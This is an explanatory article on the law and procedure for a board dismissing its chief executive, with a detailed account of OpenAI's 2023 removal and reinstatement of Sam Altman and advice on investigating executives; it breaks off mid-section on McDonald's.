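# Investigation and due process before a board removes a chief executive

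## What are the rules when a board dismisses its chief executive?

A board of directors holds final authority over a company, charity, university or similar body, and one of its main jobs is to choose the chief executive. It can also dismiss the chief executive, and in most American companies it can do so at any time, for any reason or no reason. When the stakes are high, advisers to boards recommend much more than the law requires: an outside inquiry, written findings, a chance for the executive to respond, and proper notice to every director. These steps take time and money, and a board that skips them usually hasn't broken any law.

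### Directors and officers

Delaware law matters most here because many American companies incorporate in that state wherever they do business, as did OpenAI's parent nonprofit. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's affairs are managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". In practice, most directors are part-timers who meet a few times a year and leave daily management to officers such as the chief executive and finance chief. Shareholders elect the directors, who ordinarily have one vote each, and the directors pick the officers.

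Chief executives often sit on the board as well, and they can lose one post and keep the other because the board appoints the chief executive while shareholders elect the directors. Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro Development and ran it until November 1, 2012, when the other four directors dismissed him at a regular board meeting. Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO* (2014) recounts that he stayed on as a director and agreed to serve on two board committees. The other directors could not have voted him off the board because, as Mondaq explains, only the shareholders can remove a director in a Delaware company that has shareholders.

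Shareholders cannot dismiss an officer directly, even if they own most of the company. The majority owner of Westech Capital tried to do so by writing a new bylaw (bylaws are a corporation's internal rules) that let shareholders remove officers. He then used it to dismiss the chief executive and put himself in the job. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for corporate disputes, struck down the bylaw because it would interfere too much with the board's power to manage, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015). Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* notes that a majority owner would normally elect friendly directors and have them dismiss the officer. A voting agreement among shareholders prevented Westech's majority owner from doing this. The same agreement required the shareholders who had signed it to vote the chief executive off the board if he lost the job.

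### Dismissal at will

Under Delaware's statute, officers are chosen as the bylaws prescribe or the board determines, and each serves until a successor takes over or until "resignation or removal". The statute does not set out how removal works, as the court in the Westech case noted. That is left to the bylaws, which commonly allow dismissal with or without cause. Some legislatures put the same rule in the statute. CNMI Law's *Resignation and Removal of Officers*, from the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory, provides that a board "may remove any officer at any time with or without cause".

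A board needs few votes to dismiss its chief executive. Unless the company's own documents require more, a majority of all the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of six, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive, provided the meeting was properly called.

Delaware's default rule does not give the executive a hearing, though other state statutes do restrict how some officers can be removed. County governments may remove the people they appoint only "for sufficient cause shown, and after due hearing", with an appeal to a court, under the provision reproduced in FindLaw's *Removal of appointed officers; appeal*. For certain associations under the state's agriculture title, the Delaware Code allows the board to remove an officer only for cause, by a vote of two thirds of the directors present, after ten days'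 written notice. Ordinary corporations have no such rule, but they may adopt one in their bylaws.

An executive's employment contract is separate from the office, and it can make a dismissal expensive without making it invalid. *Contract rights of officers*, a section of the nonprofit law in the D.C. Code, provides that removing an officer does not affect any contract rights the officer has. A board can therefore remove an executive immediately, but the company may still owe years of pay.

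How much a company owes a dismissed chief executive usually depends on whether the dismissal is for cause. A dismissal for cause rests on grounds listed in the contract, such as serious misconduct, and typically cancels severance pay. A dismissal without cause requires no grounds, and the company pays what it promised. In the best-known example, Disney's president, Michael Ovitz, left after fourteen months under a no-fault termination clause. His package was worth $140 million according to Insurance Journal's *Del. Supreme Court Upholds Decision in Disney Shareholder Lawsuit* (2006), or $130 million according to the law firm Morris James (2006). Shareholders sued the directors over the payment and lost. Contracts like this give a board a financial reason to investigate, since it can hardly withhold severance over misconduct it cannot prove.

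### What courts ask of the directors

Directors are fiduciaries, who hold power on behalf of others and owe duties in how they use it. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests before their own. The duty of care requires them to take reasonable steps to learn the important facts before they decide. To help them meet the duty of care, the statute protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert chosen with reasonable care, which is one reason boards hire outside lawyers even when they feel sure of the answer.

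Judges generally defer to directors when enforcing these duties. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Anyone who challenges the decision must disprove at least one of these points. Otherwise, the court will uphold the decision if it was rational, even if the judge considers it unwise.

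Arthur T. Demoulas was chief executive of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. By every account he ran the stores well, but he resisted oversight by the board, and its three independent directors dismissed him in September 2025. *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), the ruling by the Chancery judge who tried the case, upheld the dismissal.

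Laster applied two tests to the dismissal, as Delaware courts usually do. The first was whether the board had the legal power to act. The company's bylaws let it dismiss the chief executive without cause, and by the time of trial nobody disputed that the directors had followed the rules for voting. The second was fairness, meaning whether the directors had breached their duties in using that power. Demoulas had the burden of proof on this test. A stricter standard would have required the directors to prove that they acted fairly, but it applied only if he showed that at least two of the three were conflicted, careless or acting in bad faith, and he could not show this.

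The directors first suspended Demoulas after two people told them that his lieutenants were preparing employees for a walkout. One director conceded that he had not tried to verify the reports. Demoulas argued that the duty of care required the board to investigate before acting. The court rejected this argument in its opinion, which the Delaware Courts publish in full. It reasoned that gathering more information takes time and money, and that how much to gather before a decision "is itself a business judgment".

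Lawyers who advise boards read the case as a lesson in good procedure. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) calls process "often outcome-determinative" and credits the directors' success to their record of months of patience, a written list of concerns and outside advisers. Laster did rely on that record as evidence that the directors had acted in good faith, but a board with a thinner record could still have won, because the burden of proof would have stayed with the executive. Disney's directors won with a much thinner record. The trial judge found that the board fell "significantly short of the best practices of ideal corporate governance" (quoted in Cadwalader, 2005), but still held that the business judgment rule protected them.

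### When there are no shareholders

A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors serve a mission, and its funders, employees and users may have no vote. But Delaware applies much the same corporate statute to nonprofits as to companies, and its courts hold nonprofit directors to the standards they developed for company directors, as an analysis in LegalTech News explains. The power to dismiss, the duty of care and the business judgment rule therefore apply to nonprofit boards too.

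Loyalty means something different for OpenAI's directors, because the company's charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It is hard to say what a director with that duty owes to employees or investors when their interests conflict with humanity's. LegalTech News doubted that the law would let the board disregard investors and employees entirely. No court has settled the question for OpenAI.

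Companies and nonprofits also differ in what people can do if they think the board got it wrong. In a company, shareholders can elect new directors, who can rehire the old chief executive the same day. In a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors, outsiders have no such vote. State attorneys general supervise charities and can press for changes. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) covers, among other matters, new shares that would carry a vote on the directors of its for-profit company. But this oversight is slow, so investors and staff who want a dismissal reversed within days have to use other leverage. OpenAI's investors had no formal say in its governance, but, as one commentator told Fortune (2023), they had "a lot to say because they provide the capital". So although a nonprofit board is legally more secure than a company's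 board, it may not be more secure in practice.

### Due process, and the steps advisers recommend

In constitutional law, due process is a right that people hold against governments, so a private board does not owe it to anyone. This section uses the phrase in its looser boardroom sense of fair procedure before a decision: notice of the concerns, a chance to answer them, an impartial decision-maker and stated reasons.

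Leblanc (2023), in *Consulting Advice on Investigations into Possible CEO Misconduct*, turns that idea into a long checklist, with thirteen procedural rights for the executive alone. The main steps that he and other advisers urge, together with one that some organizations write into their rules, are these:

- The board tells the executive what the concerns are, so that there is something definite to answer or put right.
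- It hands the inquiry to a special committee, a small group of directors with no stake in the matter, so that neither the executive's friends nor the executive's rivals steer it.
- The committee hires independent counsel, an outside law firm without significant ties to the executive or management, because the company's usual lawyers work for the person under investigation.
- The investigators put their findings in writing, so that directors vote on evidence and can later show what they relied on.
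- The executive responds before the vote, while the board can still correct a mistake.
- Every director gets fair notice of the meeting, so that the whole board deliberates and nobody can attack the decision afterwards as an ambush.
- In some organizations the removal needs a supermajority, a share of the votes above one half such as two thirds, so that a narrow faction cannot carry it alone.

Leblanc bases this advice on his work as a consultant to boards and as an expert witness, and he does not compare boards that followed the checklist with boards that did not. His list of options includes dismissing the executive immediately if the facts are already plain and an investigation "would not add anything substantive".

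### Three grounds, three kinds of inquiry

How much of this a board needs depends on why it wants the executive gone.

Alleged misconduct raises a question of fact, such as whether the chief executive falsified expenses, harassed an employee or signed deals beyond the authority the board had given. Leblanc gives twenty-six examples, from fraud to secretly recording meetings. Someone who does not report to the chief executive needs to interview witnesses and preserve documents. The case for the full set of steps is strongest here because a wrong finding can ruin an innocent person.

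Poor performance is different, because the directors usually already have the evidence, such as the accounts, missed targets and managers who keep leaving. According to Morris James, Klaassen's dismissal from Allegro grew out of frustration with the company's results and his management style. A law firm's inquiry would add little to such a judgment. The executive can fairly expect a frank appraisal and some time to improve.

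Loss of trust is an awkward ground for dismissal. The directors may agree that the business is thriving and be unable to point to any single offense, yet believe they can no longer rely on what the chief executive tells them or get their requests carried out. Only the directors can say whether they have lost confidence, but outsiders will want to know whether they had reason to and whether they tried to repair the relationship first.

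The Market Basket directors had an answer to both questions. They gave Demoulas a written list of issues in August 2024, covering matters such as budgets and succession, and waited months while he made no concrete progress on it. At a meeting in January 2025, he asked each director in turn whether they would fire him. After the suspension that spring, the board's lawyers interviewed the directors and twenty-four current and former employees, including Demoulas, and wrote a thirty-six-page report. According to the Delaware Courts opinion, the report found that his relationship with the board had "broken down irretrievably" and that he had condoned, and more likely orchestrated, a plan for a walkout and boycott if the board dismissed him. Cases often combine a loss of trust with findings about conduct, as this one did. A board that says it has lost trust in someone's honesty has made an accusation,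 even if it didn't mean to, and people will ask for the evidence.

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. They appear to have had the legal power to dismiss him, but he was back in the job within days. A slower, fuller procedure might have made the decision last, or it might only have given him more time to stop it.

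## What did OpenAI's directors do in November 2023?

On November 16, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. They told him and the public the next day, and by the night of November 21 the board had agreed to take him back. The fullest evidence of how the four reached their decision comes from sworn testimony that several of them gave years later in a lawsuit about something else.

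Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. His lawyers used Altman's dismissal to argue that Altman could not be trusted, while OpenAI's lawyers pressed witnesses on how little the directors had checked. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. The verdict did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman or whether they handled his dismissal well.

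The main witnesses all had something at stake. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who removed Sam Altman, left the board when he returned. Ilya Sutskever, another of the four, put his holding in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, supplied much of the evidence against Altman and has since co-founded an AI company.

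### Six directors

Several directors left OpenAI's board in 2023, including LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, and by the autumn six remained. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, three of them worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Toner, a researcher on AI policy; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora. If Altman and Brockman opposed a dismissal, the three non-employee directors would need Sutskever's vote to reach a majority.

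Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", according to his testimony under oath in October 2025, before the trial (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible until the other directors left. He had been waiting for a board on which the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he testified at the trial in May 2026, Reuters reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. This differs slightly from the deposition, in which he said that he had considered the idea for a year and compiled a memo only after other directors asked for it.

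One of those directors, Toner, had reason to worry about her own seat. In October 2023 she published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival AI company. He told the lawyers that he had found it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported the idea. According to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, the jury also heard that Altman had told Sutskever that another director wanted Toner to resign, and that this director denied ever saying so. Toner and her colleagues could take the episode as further evidence of Altman's dishonesty, but she was also judging a chief executive who had recently been discussing her removal.

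### Why they distrusted Altman

Toner testified at the trial that no single act led to the dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with "honesty and candor" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said the process began when Sutskever asked to talk and told her he had serious concerns. But the non-employee directors already had concerns of their own, and she said Sutskever's and Murati's had materially advanced them.

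Some of the directors' complaints were about what Altman told the board or failed to tell it. Toner learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter. She had said publicly before the trial that the board found out this way, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). At the trial, she added that she had not been surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little about what the company was doing. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch who now works for Musk's company Neuralink, also testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

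The directors also objected to Altman's role in the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of insiders for a book on Altman, found that a director heard by chance in the summer of 2023 that something was odd about the fund. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which summarized an extract from the book, says the board took months to learn that Altman owned it. Field and Lopatto wrote that, in the testimony they heard, his lack of candor about the fund was the primary reason for the dismissal. That does not fit easily with Toner's insistence that there was a pattern of behavior.

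Altman responded to this complaint at the trial, testifying that he had never received money from the fund and had held the position only temporarily. He said he was the only member of the executive team without a stake in OpenAI, and that putting anyone else in the role would have caused tax problems. His answer addresses whether he profited, but the directors had complained that he did not tell them.

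In the winter of 2022, Altman misstated to the board which safety approvals GPT-4 had received, according to Hagey's account as summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Murati testified that, in a separate incident, Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

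McCauley grouped her worries into "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She believed others at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. OpenAI's nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

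Altman denied trying to deceive anyone. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Altman attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings".

These complaints needed different kinds of inquiry. The directors knew firsthand what Altman had or hadn't told them about ChatGPT and the fund, but they had not seen how he treated his executives. For that they relied mostly on Sutskever, who relied mostly on Murati.

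### The 52-page memo

After several conversations with Sutskever, the non-employee directors asked him for supporting material. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots, though it might have come from all three directors together. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo, which on its first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He also sent the board a second memo he had written, criticizing Brockman. He testified that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action against Altman.

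Ilya Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three non-employee directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever said that he had been "pretty careful" in writing the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he included them to build up a picture from many small pieces of evidence. He had witnessed some of the events himself. In one section he described Altman telling him and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run. Much of the rest was secondhand, and Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, took him through it item by item:

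- Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap.
- He wrote that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe. This also came from Murati. He did not check it with Brockman, and said that it hadn't occurred to him to do so.
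- He accused Altman of lying to Murati about what an executive named Jason Kwon thought of the safety review for a model called GPT-4 Turbo. He did not speak to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.
- He named Peter Welinder as a witness to one episode. To his knowledge, neither he nor any other director spoke to Welinder about it.
- He described meetings between Murati and Altman at which Diane Yoon had been present. He did not speak to Yoon.

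In the memo, he suggested that the directors might want to talk to certain people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so, and he did not recall any discussion with other directors about interviewing the people he had named. A director may have made inquiries without telling him.

Eddy asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake. Sutskever replied that such knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". He admitted that he had believed he knew Altman's position on the GPT-4 Turbo review when he did not. Still, when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. His testimony shows that much of the memo was untested when the directors relied on it, but it does not show that the memo was wrong.

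Murati later repeated some of her criticisms under oath, testifying that Altman had set executives against each other, undermined her and at times deceived her. Her testimony gives the memo some support, although she had already supplied most of its evidence.

Murati had also taken complaints to Altman directly. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated September 30, 2022, which Murati apparently shared with him. In it she wrote that constant panic about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn", and she asked him to bring his concerns to her instead of letting her hear of them from others. So Altman had apparently heard some of this criticism more than a year before his dismissal, but from a subordinate who wanted him to manage better.

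Khaleej Times reported Murati's testimony that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. The memo drew most heavily on Murati, who by her account disagreed with what its author wanted to do. Toner described Murati's role differently, testifying that the directors' conversations with her had been "a significant factor" in the decision and complaining that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team so.

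### The vote and the announcement

Field reported that on November 16 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed the document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They left out Altman and Brockman, the other two directors, and did not consult Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, before deciding.

Under questioning, Toner confirmed that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side of the story. They also had not pulled either man's personnel file or sought input from investors or customers, Field and Lopatto reported.

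The directors told Altman on November 17 that they were removing him. He testified that they said only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) report of his testimony. He recalled saying that if the decision was made, this was "a terrible way to execute it", and they replied that it was too late to stop. This is Altman's account of the call, but it fits what the directors published that day and what Toner confirmed about the process.

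The board said in its public statement that "a deliberative review process" had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors wrote that his lack of candor had hindered the board in doing its job and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as president, and he quit the same day. Fan and Nguyen (2025) report in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that, by Brockman's account, Murati was the only member of the management team who had known about Altman's removal in advance.

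### What the lawyers advised

The directors took legal advice. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the dismissal, interviewed "advisors to the prior Board", according to OpenAI. The directors followed legal advice when they limited the announcement to a single general charge. Most of the other advice has stayed private, as legal advice usually does.

At the trial, Sutskever, who had also signed the dismissal, criticized his fellow directors for rushing, for lacking experience and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good", as WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reported. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reported that governance experts considered poor governance a likelier cause than bad legal advice.

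Outsiders can't determine who was at fault without knowing what the lawyers recommended. If the lawyers told the directors to investigate first and the directors declined, the board is at fault. If the lawyers advised them to act quickly and stay silent, the lawyers share the fault. Either way, the decision was the directors' responsibility. Relying on an adviser may protect directors from liability, but it doesn't help them persuade skeptical staff.

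Toner told an interviewer that, after the dismissal, a lawyer for the company had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). By then, the company's lawyers and the board's were not on the same side.

### Five days

The directors do not seem to have expected much resistance. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled that he "had not expected [the employees] to feel strongly either way". On November 18, the day after the announcement, news outlets reported that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back, under pressure from investors and staff.

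The executives met the directors and told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit director might hold that view in good conscience, since the board's duty was to humanity, not the company, but it was a hard thing to tell people whose jobs depended on the outcome. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but he did not agree at the time.

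That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know who had made the first approach. He remembered a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said he was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. Toner testified that she had thought the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto.

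On Sunday, November 19, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. In a statement, the directors stood by their decision to remove Altman and wrote that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they again gave no details.

Murati seems to have heard more than the public did. Field described 78 messages that she and Altman exchanged over fourteen hours, including one from the early hours of Monday in which she told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Yet Robertson and colleagues reported that she later testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the dismissal. Both can be true if the directors gave her their reasons and she found them inadequate, or if her complaint was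 about what they told everyone else. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought that Murati's own support would have done much to legitimize the decision.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter that day threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned, according to Fan and Nguyen. Field puts the eventual number at more than 750. Murati's name came first. The employees criticized how the board had carried out the dismissal as well as the result, writing that "the process" had jeopardized their work and undermined the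 company.

Sutskever signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he publicly said he "deeply regrets" his part in the board's actions. He also threatened to quit unless the board resigned. His change of side left three of the original four directors defending the decision.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Brockman also came back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, joined the board as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at that point.

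Some of those who had pushed hardest to reverse Altman's removal still did not know what he was supposed to have done. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candor, WIRED reported. He called the directors' handling of the affair "amateur city".

### "Deliberative" or "abridged"?

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale to review the dismissal. OpenAI released a summary of the firm's findings, and both sides could cite parts of it in their favor.

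WilmerHale found that the old board had acted "on an abridged timeframe", without advance notice to key stakeholders, "without a full inquiry" and without giving Altman a chance to address its concerns. It also found that the board had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

The firm supported the directors on other points. It found that they had acted within their broad discretion, that their November 17 announcement had accurately recounted their decision and reasons, and that a breakdown of trust with Altman had led to the dismissal. But it found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

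"Deliberative review process" and "abridged timeframe" describe somewhat different things, though they are hard to reconcile. The directors had deliberated, having discussed Altman among themselves more than once and read a long memo about him, but they had not investigated. WilmerHale's finding that the announcement was accurate covered the decision and the rationales, and the summary does not specifically endorse the phrase about the review process. A reader in November 2023 could easily have taken that phrase to mean that somebody had interviewed witnesses.

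Sutskever's testimony is closer to WilmerHale's description than to the board's. He said in his deposition that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. This is consistent with the testimony about safety reviews, where the directors' complaint was mainly that Altman had been untruthful about whether products had been reviewed. They could object to that without believing that any product was dangerous.

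Some would argue that such conduct obliged the board to act. Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about nonprofit governance, and they asked him to assume certain facts. If Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one, Schizer said, a board should not tolerate it even if the model turned out to be safe, as The Mendocino Voice reported. His answer depends on assumed facts that the directors had not established before they voted.

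The table sets what the directors did before the announcement against the steps that advisers recommend, including the supermajority that some organizations require.

| Step | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the executive what the concerns are | Skipped | Murati had raised complaints of her own with Altman in 2022. The directors did not put their case to him before deciding. |
| Give the inquiry to a special committee without a stake | Partly taken | The three non-employee directors discussed the matter apart from Altman and Brockman. They ran no full inquiry, and Altman had recently discussed Toner's removal. |
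| Hire independent counsel to investigate | Partly taken | The directors took legal advice, but they acted without the full inquiry that outside counsel would normally run. |
| Put the findings in writing | Partly taken | Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. It set out allegations, many of them secondhand, from a director who already favored dismissal. |
| Hear the executive before the vote | Skipped | Altman learned of the decision after the four directors had signed it. |
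| Give every director fair notice | Skipped | The four directors acted without Altman and Brockman. |
| Secure a supermajority | Taken, in effect | Four of six directors signed, which is exactly two thirds. |

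## Who should investigate a chief executive?

Much of the case against Sam Altman rested on a memo by a director who already favored dismissing him. Most large organizations employ people to look into complaints about staff, but a complaint about the chief executive requires them to investigate their own boss.

### Why the usual investigators have a conflict

The general counsel, a company's senior in-house lawyer, usually reports to the chief executive, who has a large say in the lawyer's pay and prospects. A general counsel who investigates the chief executive therefore risks the job by finding misconduct, and will struggle to persuade anyone of a finding that clears the chief executive, even if it is right. Sally Yates, a former acting US attorney general who is now a partner at the law firm King & Spalding, discussed this problem with members of audit committees, which oversee companies'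 accounts. She told them not to involve the general counsel if the conduct of an executive to whom the general counsel reports might be at issue, according to Tapestry Networks' *The audit committee's role in special investigations* (2022).

Executives may also not realize that in-house lawyers represent the company, not them. Troutman, another law firm, advises in-house lawyers to tell an accused executive plainly that they are not the executive's lawyers and need not keep the conversation secret. A chief executive who has confided in the same lawyer for years may find this hard to grasp.

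Human resources is no better placed, because its head may be a friend of the chief executive. Shareholders alleged this about McDonald's in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023), a ruling in which the judge had to assume that their allegations were true. According to the ruling, Steve Easterbrook, chief executive from 2015, promoted a close friend, David Fairhurst, to run human resources worldwide, so a complaint to human resources about Easterbrook would have gone to his friend's department. At a staff party in November 2018, Fairhurst pulled a female employee onto his lap in front of more than thirty colleagues. The company had a zero-tolerance policy, but Easterbrook proposed that Fairhurst lose half his bonus and keep his job, and the board's audit committee agreed. Former managers said that human resources leaders ignored complaints about executives.

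The company's regular outside law firm depends on management for future work and may have advised on the conduct under investigation. Leblanc treats it as no more independent than the in-house lawyers.

### Setting up the inquiry

A board first has to judge whether the complaint is serious enough for a formal inquiry. Some of the directors who met Yates were wary of starting one too early because, as one said, "it is hard to dial back". Leblanc would judge seriousness by the possible damage to the organization's reputation, not by the money involved, and he thinks a single incident can be enough. For milder concerns, he suggests that two directors meet the chief executive and keep a note, or that the board send a letter of concern, hire a coach who reports back to it, or require the chief executive to take a two-week vacation. These steps may solve the problem, and they leave a dated record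 if they don't.

If the board goes ahead, it passes a resolution that gives the inquiry to a special committee. Markel and Murray, in *Internal Investigations Special Committees Resource*, say the resolution should state the reasons for the inquiry, its scope, and whether the committee will decide the matter or only make recommendations. If the full board keeps the final decision, they want the resolution to state that the committee's findings do not need the board's approval. Directors can then disagree about what to do but cannot change the findings. The resolution should also let the committee order the company to preserve documents, interview any current employee, and hire its own lawyers and experts at the company's expense.

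Markel and Murray recommend a committee of at least two members, preferably three, with none from management. They advise boards to assume that somebody will challenge the members' independence in court, and to look well beyond financial ties. Judges have doubted directors' independence because of a jointly owned private plane, a fifty-year friendship, and strong links to the same university. On a small board, few directors may be independent enough. The board can then add new independent directors, which OpenAI did only after its dismissal of its chief executive had failed. New directors should expect to stay on after the inquiry ends.

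The committee's counsel should represent only the committee and be independent of both management and the rest of the board. Lawyers at Haynes Boone add that counsel should have no conflict involving the company's ordinary business (Giammittorio, McDonald and Moody (2026), in *When Misconduct Reaches the C-Suite, Who Investigates?*). Leblanc would also keep the committee off the company's email and online board portal during the inquiry.

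The committee and its lawyers then agree on a written scope. Yates told the audit committee members that boards often fail to define what they have hired the law firm to investigate. She recommended that boards ask the firm at the start for a plan with rough dates for collecting documents and interviewing employees, and accept that the plan will change. Giammittorio and colleagues recommend that the scope cover the core allegations and any reasonably related conduct, and that the committee revisit it as facts emerge.

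### Collecting the evidence

Investigators should secure the evidence before the executive can destroy it. They usually do this with a legal hold, a notice that tells employees not to delete anything relevant, but the notice also reveals the inquiry. Giammittorio and colleagues suggest that in very sensitive cases, technical staff quietly switch off routine deletion on the company's systems instead. Troutman likewise says it may be right to collect an executive's files from company systems before the executive knows about the inquiry.

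Relevant messages may be on personal phones, in cloud storage or in apps that erase them automatically. Giammittorio and colleagues now also include the records of AI tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Directors' messages matter too, and disappearing email, which Sutskever used for his memo, is a poor way to keep evidence.

Investigators eventually have to tell the executive about the investigation. In *Investigating the C-Suite*, Murphy and Hitchcock (2026) think it is often prudent to do so fairly early, since the executive is usually a key witness and may point to evidence nobody else knows about. They weigh this against the risk that the executive will destroy records or get subordinates to align their stories, which they describe as very common. Some boards put the executive on leave to reduce this risk.

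The committee's lawyers normally conduct the interviews. They begin with an Upjohn warning, named after a US Supreme Court case. They explain that they represent the committee and not the witness, that the conversation is confidential, and that only the committee may choose to disclose it. Investigators must decide whether to interview the executive first, which commits the executive to an account before the other evidence is gathered, or last, when they know enough to test that account.

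Witnesses have good reason to be nervous, because the executive under investigation may still be running the company after the inquiry. Leblanc suggests meeting them away from the office and outside working hours, and leaving names out of the report where necessary. Murphy and Hitchcock advise against promising complete confidentiality, since investigators may not be able to provide it. They recommend reminding each witness that the company forbids retaliation and, in harassment cases, keeping the complainant's identity from the executive.

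They also suggest that the chief executive's own assistant could arrange interviews and fetch documents without starting rumors. Assistants did this in several inquiries into chief executives or their deputies, with the chief executive's knowledge and support. An assistant can get documents without resistance, but a frightened witness who receives an invitation from the chief executive's office might not believe that the inquiry is independent.

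The lawyers report to the committee at regular intervals. Murphy and Hitchcock want these updates to contain only the facts found so far, so that the directors don't settle on a conclusion before the investigation ends.

### What McDonald's missed

On October 16, 2019, McDonald's received an allegation that Easterbrook was having a relationship with an employee, which company policy prohibited. The independent directors ordered outside lawyers to investigate. The employee told the lawyers that the relationship was consensual, had lasted a few weeks, and had consisted of text messages and video calls. Easterbrook agreed. The lawyers asked him whether he had ever had a sexual relationship with any other employee, and he said no. They searched the pictures, videos and texts on his company phone and found nothing to contradict him. McDonald's gave this account in the complaint attached to its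 *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the US securities regulator.

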